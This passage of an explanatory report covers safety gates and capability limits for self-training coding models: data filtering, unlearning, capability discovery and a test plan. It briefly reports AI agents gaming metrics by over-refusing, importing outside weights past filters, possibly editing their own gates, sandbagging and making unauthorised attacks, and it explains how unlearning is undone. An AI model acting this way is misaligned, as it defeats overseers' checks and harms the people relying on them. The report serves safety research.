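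REUSE accepted no false improvements in 60 runs, and its average gain of 7.02 points with 2,000 examples was almost the same as the best-score method's. These results are impressive, but they come from only one fairly simple task.

The guarantee holds only if the test examples played no part in developing the system. Public coding benchmarks may not meet this condition, because a language model's pretraining data may include their questions or answers. Even when the condition is met, the guarantee covers only average performance on tasks of the same kind as the test. A change could pass REUSE, improve the system's coding, and also make it better at hacking or less careful with private data. Sun and colleagues leave safety measures to future work.

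### What a gate can guarantee

A self-improving system needs a gate, a rule that decides whether to accept each change. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, asked when such a system can still learn reliably from limited data. They found that there must be a limit on how flexible the whole family of classifiers is that the system could reach by following its own rules for self-modification.

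VC dimension measures how flexible a family of classifiers is. It is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. If the family that the system can reach has a finite VC dimension, a large enough sample will let the system get close to the best classifier in it, whatever the data are like. If the VC dimension is infinite, no sample size is large enough for every problem.

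For example, a system might separate two groups of data points with a curve and make the curve more complicated whenever that improves the fit. Each change would look like progress, but without a limit on complexity, the system could end up fitting noise in its sample and do badly on new points.

Wang and colleagues propose a gate that accepts a change only if it improves the score on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps the system within a family whose flexibility the developers limited in advance. With high probability, every accepted change reduces the true error by at least a chosen amount. If the error starts at 30%, cannot fall below 10%, and must drop by at least 2 points with each change, the gate can accept at most ten changes.

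A finite VC dimension does not rule out dangerous abilities. VC dimension measures how many patterns a family of classifiers can fit, regardless of whether those patterns are useful for writing software or attacking it. A neural network of fixed size can learn to hack even though its VC dimension is generally finite.

The theorem also assumes that all the data come from one unchanging distribution, so it provides no guarantee about other domains. The gate also has to stay fixed. If the system can edit it, something has to guard it, and the paper doesn't claim to have solved that problem.

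*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) examines gates meant to block unsafe changes. Many of these gates accept or reject a change based on a few measurements, such as benchmark scores in a self-training loop. Safe and unsafe changes can produce the same measurements, so a gate that accepts more safe changes will usually accept more unsafe ones too.

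Suppose the measurements follow two bell curves of the same width, one for safe changes and one for unsafe changes, with their centres s standard deviations apart. If the gate accepts a share δ of the unsafe changes, the largest share of safe changes it can accept is:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + s)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If the gate may accept only one in 1,000 unsafe changes and the curves are one standard deviation apart, it can accept at most about 2% of the safe ones. With a better test that puts the curves three standard deviations apart, it can accept at most about 46%. If the test doesn't separate safe changes from unsafe ones at all, the gate accepts one in 1,000 of each. A coding benchmark could easily fail to separate changes that make a model better at helping with a biological attack from changes that don't.

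Scrivens also proves a result about loops that never stop. No gate of this kind can keep the total risk finite while accepting improvements for ever if the chance of accepting an unsafe change at step n falls roughly in proportion to 1/n², or follows a similar pattern. There are exceptions when the risk falls extremely slowly. Real loops are finite, so the practical question is how many improvements a developer would lose. In Scrivens's example, a gate that considers a million changes, with a total risk allowance of one unsafe acceptance, can accept at most about 87 safe ones.

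A gate can avoid this trade-off by accepting only changes that are mathematically proven safe. One method starts from weights already known to be safe and calculates how far they can move before the model's behaviour could become unsafe. If the safety margin is m and behaviour changes by at most L per unit of movement in the weights, any weight change smaller than m/L is safe.

Scrivens tried this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by adjusting 147,456 added parameters. The gate accepted about 35% of the safe changes and none of the unsafe ones, but the proof relied on an estimate of L. Without that estimate, the method worked only with 17,408 parameters or fewer. The method also needs an exact mathematical definition of "safe", and nobody has one that covers whether a language model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

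## What does limit a model's capabilities, and what would reveal unmeasured ones?

Keeping hazardous material out of pretraining is the most durable way researchers have tested to limit a model's capabilities. That limit can still fail if someone later supplies the missing information, and a training loop that collects its own data might supply it by accident. A developer also needs to test for skills outside the measured domains. Several such tests require fairly few resources, but each misses some kinds of skills.

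### Filtering the pretraining data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without documents on "dual-use" biology. Dual-use biology can help both medical research and weapons development. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

The filter had up to two stages. First, a program searched each document for terms on a blocklist. A language model had compiled the list from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in. Second, a small classifier checked the documents the blocklist had caught and restored the harmless ones. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The team used the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens of one version, and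 otherwise removed everything the blocklist caught.

The team measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, while random guessing would score 25%, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version, the models rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at about chance on this second version, and did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

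The team then tried to restore the knowledge with further training. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, more than ten times as much training as the best defences applied after pretraining could withstand. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of harmful topics.

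However, filtering didn't stop the models from using information in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made this much harder, but no defence worked when the team retrained a model and also gave it the abstract. A model with a search tool could therefore look up facts it hadn't learned, at least those that are easy to find.

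The tests covered factual knowledge, not the planning or laboratory skill a real attack would need. Filtering seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to push into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small set of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness needs no particular facts. If so, filtering wouldn't prevent the changes in behaviour that narrow training can cause.

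### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter set to catch more hazardous text also deletes more useful text. At one setting, O'Brien's classifier caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. It would leave 20,000 hazardous documents in a collection that started with a million.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens rather than whole documents. They give GPT-2 as an example of why this might help. It was trained on English documents but learned some basic French from the occasional French phrases in them. A filter that judged whole documents would have had to delete a lot of English to prevent this.

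The models were too small to test for real dangerous skills, so the researchers tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens. In one method, the model could read these tokens but didn't learn to predict them. The other method also replaced them in the text with a blank marker.

The effect grew as model size increased from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model trained with the blank markers predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology, and matched them in other subjects. They were also easier to train to refuse medical questions, probably because they could distinguish familiar subjects from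 unfamiliar ones.

When the researchers deliberately added errors to the classifier's labels, even a small increase made the filter much less effective. Deleting more text could compensate, but it also weakened the model's other capabilities somewhat. Rathi and Radford warn that a much larger model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that get past the filter, or from examples it finds with a search tool.

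The greater difficulty for a coding model is that so much useful text could also help with hacking. A filter can remove virology without much harm to a programming assistant, but removing everything that helps with hacking would also remove explanations of memory errors, network protocols and security patches, which a good programmer needs. Filtering is therefore a more promising limit on biological skills than on hacking, the dangerous skill that a coding loop seems most likely to strengthen.

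### Storing knowledge where it can be removed

Another approach lets the model read hazardous text but tries to keep what it learns in a separate part of the network. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, call their version selective gradient masking. They divide the weights into a small reserved part, θ_f, and the rest, θ_r. With step size η and gradients g_f and g_r, training works like this:

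- On text labelled hazardous, θ_f changes by −η g_f and θ_r stays fixed.
- On text labelled safe, the program sets θ_f to zero for that step, and θ_r changes by −η g_r.
- On text with no clear label, both parts train as usual.

When training ends, the developer permanently sets θ_f to zero. The rest of the network has already learned to work without θ_f, so it should lose little else.

This method works better than filtering when some hazardous text is unlabelled, because once the reserved part starts to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes that part too. Shilov and colleagues tested this on a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. Their method removed more Spanish than filtering did whenever some of the Spanish stories were unlabelled, although the model's English was slightly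 worse.

They also removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%. The model needed 92 million tokens of retraining to regain the biology, about as many as models trained on filtered data needed.

Both of these methods require control over pretraining, which a company that starts from somebody else's model doesn't have. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move knowledge within an existing model. It is designed for mixture-of-experts models like Flint, which send each token through only a few of their parts, called experts. The method adds experts, trains the model to move hazardous knowledge into them, and then removes them.

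The move is incomplete so far. The remaining network kept 30.5 to 36.6 points of its WMDP-Bio score until a further clean-up step removed them. Before using such a method on Flint, a developer would want to know how easily retraining could reverse the clean-up, because other changes to finished models have been easy to undo.

### Unlearning after training

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. One leading method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the model so that its internal activity is close to random noise on hazardous topics but follows its usual patterns on other topics. It takes much less compute than pretraining a new model, and the first test results can look excellent.

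The results don't last as long. In the Wikipedia experiment, a model treated with RMU regained its biology knowledge after 13 million tokens of retraining, about a seventh of what the gradient-masking model needed. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing RMU took about a thirteenth as many tokens as undoing the removal of medical tokens. The RMU model started out much worse at predicting medical text, but it improved sharply almost as soon as retraining began. This suggests that much of the knowledge was still in the weights and RMU had only blocked access to it.

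A low score after unlearning therefore poorly predicts how long the limit will last. O'Brien and colleagues say attackers can usually undo existing safeguards of this kind within a few hundred training steps. Unlearning can still be useful as a second layer of protection, especially for a company that keeps the weights private and controls who can retrain the model.

### Would these limits survive a self-training loop?

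In these experiments, people chose the retraining text. A self-training loop selects much of its own text, so how long a limit lasts depends on what it trains on.

A closed loop like Absolute Zero probably wouldn't teach a filtered model the knowledge it lacks, because practicing on its own coding puzzles gives it no facts about viruses.

A loop with internet access, by contrast, could undo a filter without anyone intending it to. Suppose it gathers 10 billion tokens of web text to improve a coding model, and 1% of that text is about biology. Those 100 million tokens are slightly more than Shilov's small model needed to relearn the subject. The comparison is rough, since O'Brien's larger models resisted 300 million tokens of more specialised text.

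The loop could also bypass the filter in one step by swapping in a finished model from elsewhere, as some PostTrainBench agents did. A stronger teacher model could also pass on what the filter had removed.

For a filter to last, a developer would have to apply it to everything the loop trains on, including other models' answers, and prevent the loop from importing weights. The loop must also be unable to edit the filter's code. An agent that can edit its own training pipeline might remove a slow filter simply because the next version then trains faster and scores higher.

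### Testing for losses, and for gains

The simplest way to find unmeasured capabilities is to give every new version the same tests in areas the loop isn't trying to improve. An Anthropic project shows how much such tests can miss. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and built on whatever scored best.

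The rules disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's general ability. The check took only minutes to run and consisted of 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 prompts from the instruction-following test IFEval. A method failed if the new model's 95% confidence interval on any test lay entirely below the original model's.

The check used so few questions that it could detect only drops of about 11 to 13 points or more. All ten winning methods passed, although they all lowered the IFEval score, five of them by 9.5 to 12.0 points, and one also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. Anthropic says in its summary that the agents improved behaviour "without degrading capabilities", which is more than the check can support. Chen and colleagues say in an appendix that the check can rule out a collapse in ability but can't show that ability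 is unchanged.

Looking at the ten results together would have revealed the problem, because instruction following fell in all of them. If the methods had no effect on instruction following and the results were independent, the chance of that would be about one in 1,000. Several methods started from the same model, so the results weren't fully independent, but the pattern is still hard to attribute to chance.

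Comparing the two models question by question would also have detected smaller falls, with no extra questions. At a score of 60% on 200 questions, each model's confidence interval extends about 6.8 points either way, so the two intervals stop overlapping only after a fall of 13.6 points. In a question-by-question comparison, if the models get different results on 20% of the questions, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.2/200), or 3.2 points. A fall of a little over 6 points would be statistically significant.

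The check also tested only for losses, so a method that made a model much better at chemistry or hacking would have passed. This hardly mattered for Anthropic's project, but in a self-trained coding model, an unexpected gain may be more dangerous than a loss.

Side checks work much better when someone has foreseen the problem. In two longer runs, on models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, the team added checks for incoherent answers, signs that the model had detected it was being tested, and refusal of harmless requests. Refusing everything is an easy way for a model to look safe, and the agents often used it. Of the 73 versions rejected in the smaller model's run, 69 refused too much. One of them scored 48.0 on the main safety measure, while the best version that passed scored 21.6.

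The project also shows why one test per area isn't enough. In one run, the agents worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that uses instructions hidden in a document to take over a model. Their best method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score. On two other tests of the same weakness, it closed 2% of the gap on one and worsened the score on the other. A developer who used only one hacking test could overestimate or underestimate a model's hacking ability just as badly.

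### Having a model look for surprises

Fixed tests can reveal only the capabilities their designers thought to include. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025), by Lu, Hu and Clune, uses a model to write the tests. One model, the scientist, proposes a family of tasks, such as manipulating strings of text, and writes several examples with instructions. Another model, the subject, attempts them. The scientist then uses the results to propose more tasks, looking for interesting or surprising successes and failures. The same model can play both roles.

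A program can check the answers to some tasks. A language model judges the others, on the reasoning that a good solution is often easier to recognise than to produce. When the researchers tried the method on GPT, Claude and Llama models, it produced thousands of tasks, which they grouped into dozens of broader skills and weaknesses.

This is useful for a self-trained model because nobody has to guess in advance where it has improved. A developer could give the same discovered tasks to the starting model and look for the largest differences between the two models' results. This mainly requires computing time, plus the work of reading the results.

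But the search covers only the tasks the scientist writes. A scientist with safety training may refuse to write realistic tasks about weapons, and one that is weak in chemistry may write poor chemistry tasks. If a model tests itself, it may overlook the same things in both roles. A judge can also mistake a confident wrong answer for evidence of a skill. The method is therefore better at finding capabilities a developer hadn't considered than at showing that none remain.

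### Training on a dangerous subject as a test

A more direct way to find a latent skill is to train a copy of the model on the dangerous subject and see how quickly it improves. O'Brien and colleagues did this to test their filter, but a developer could run the same experiment on a self-trained model. Each of their runs took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost about $136 at an assumed price of $4 per processor-hour.

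The data costs far more. The makers of the WMDP tests and datasets, which cover more than biology, reported spending over $200,000 on them. A dataset that taught real weapons skills would be harder to make and dangerous to keep. The retrained copy might be dangerous too, so the developer would have to secure it and delete it afterwards.

How fast a model improves is more informative than its final score, because almost any model will learn something from enough training. A sharp early rise, as with the RMU models, suggests that the model already had the knowledge, while a slow rise suggests that it is learning it for the first time. Running the experiment on both the starting model and the self-trained one would show whether self-training had made the skill easier to elicit.

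A rise in the score can also be misleading. O'Brien's team trained some models on documents containing false information about biological threats, hoping to make them even more ignorant of the subject, but the filtered models' scores often went up. The team thinks the documents may have made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions. A developer should test models on practical tasks as well as multiple-choice questions, and compare the results with those from training on harmless text of a similar style.

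### What existing rules ask for

Most safety rules for AI developers start with a list of known dangers. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also names several others that OpenAI wants to study further but treats less strictly, including sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They also agree to look for other serious risks and to run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties. These commitments would cover many of the unplanned skills a self-training loop might produce.

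However, these commitments apply only to models with "systemic risk", and EU law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate is that training takes six calculations per active parameter per token, so Flint, with 2.5 billion active parameters, would have to be trained on about 670 trillion tokens to reach that level. Flint is probably far below it, so the commitments wouldn't apply unless regulators decided that it posed a systemic risk for other reasons.

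*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) deals with AI systems that do much of the work of building other AI systems. It recommends that developers keep a thorough understanding of how their models are trained, tested and judged safe, even when those steps are automated. It also recommends that they detect agents that misuse computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs, tell their governments quickly about catastrophic risks that emerge, and, if rapid self-improvement becomes possible, protect critical software from theft.

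The first recommendation is the most relevant here, because a developer who sees only each new version's coding score doesn't understand how the model is changing. But the paper sets out general aims and leaves the choice of tests to the developer.

### A test plan for a coding model

Suppose a company plans to run a self-training loop for 50 versions and then publish the weights of the last one. It can't recall copies once people have downloaded them, so the most demanding tests have to come before release. A reasonable plan might look like this:

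| When | What to test | What would stop the loop or the release |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop starts | The starting model, with many attempts at each hacking, biology and chemistry task | A skill that is already too dangerous to publish |
| Every version | 800 short tasks in each of eight areas outside the coding benchmarks | A confirmed gain in a dangerous skill, or a clear decline in safe behaviour |
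| Every tenth version | Long hacking tasks with good tools, capability discovery led by a different model, and work as an agent | A new dangerous skill, or unauthorised actions |
| Before release | Copies of the first and last versions, retrained on hazardous material | Much faster learning by the last version |

The eight areas might be exploit writing, biology, chemistry, persuasion, deception, handling private data, office work and languages other than English. The last two aren't dangerous, but changes in them would show how far the loop's effects spread. The company should use several different tests within each area.

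Evaluators should compare each version with the starting model as well as with the version before it. A gain of half a point per version would look like noise, but it would add up to 25 points over 50 versions.

The company also has to decide how large a change should raise an alarm. Testing 50 versions in eight areas means 400 comparisons with the starting model. At the usual 5% significance level, about 20 of these would raise an alarm even if nothing had changed. Requiring a difference of three standard errors would reduce that to about one.

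If two versions get different results on 20% of the 800 tasks, the standard error is about 1.6 points, and the alarm would go off at a difference of 4.7 points. It would catch a real gain of 7 points about 92% of the time, but a gain of 3 points only about 14% of the time. For skills the starting model lacks entirely, such as writing a working exploit for a difficult flaw, a person should look at even a single success.

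The tests of the model as an agent should include a task that it can't complete without breaking the rules. After its models made unauthorised attacks, Anthropic added a test of this kind, a faulty hacking challenge with no permitted solution. A model passes if it stops and reports the fault, and fails if it attacks something else to get the answer, which is a problem that the coding score probably wouldn't show.

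The company should keep all of these results out of the loop, or the loop could start to optimise for them. Even a bare rejection gives the loop a little information, so the company should keep some tasks unused until the end. It should also log all the data the loop collects and filter out any hazardous biology before training.

Suppose version 23 scores 6 points higher than the starting model at writing exploits. The company pauses the loop and repeats the test with new tasks. If the gain is real, a person looks through the training data added since the last version that showed no gain. If the loop downloaded hacking tutorials, for example, the company can delete them, go back to the earlier version and resume the loop. The company should also discard any training examples that version 23 wrote, since training on them could pass on its traits.

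If the gain came from ordinary coding practice, going back to an earlier version won't help for long, because the next versions will probably improve in the same way. The company would then have to either stop the loop early or keep the weights private so that it can control who uses the model and for what.
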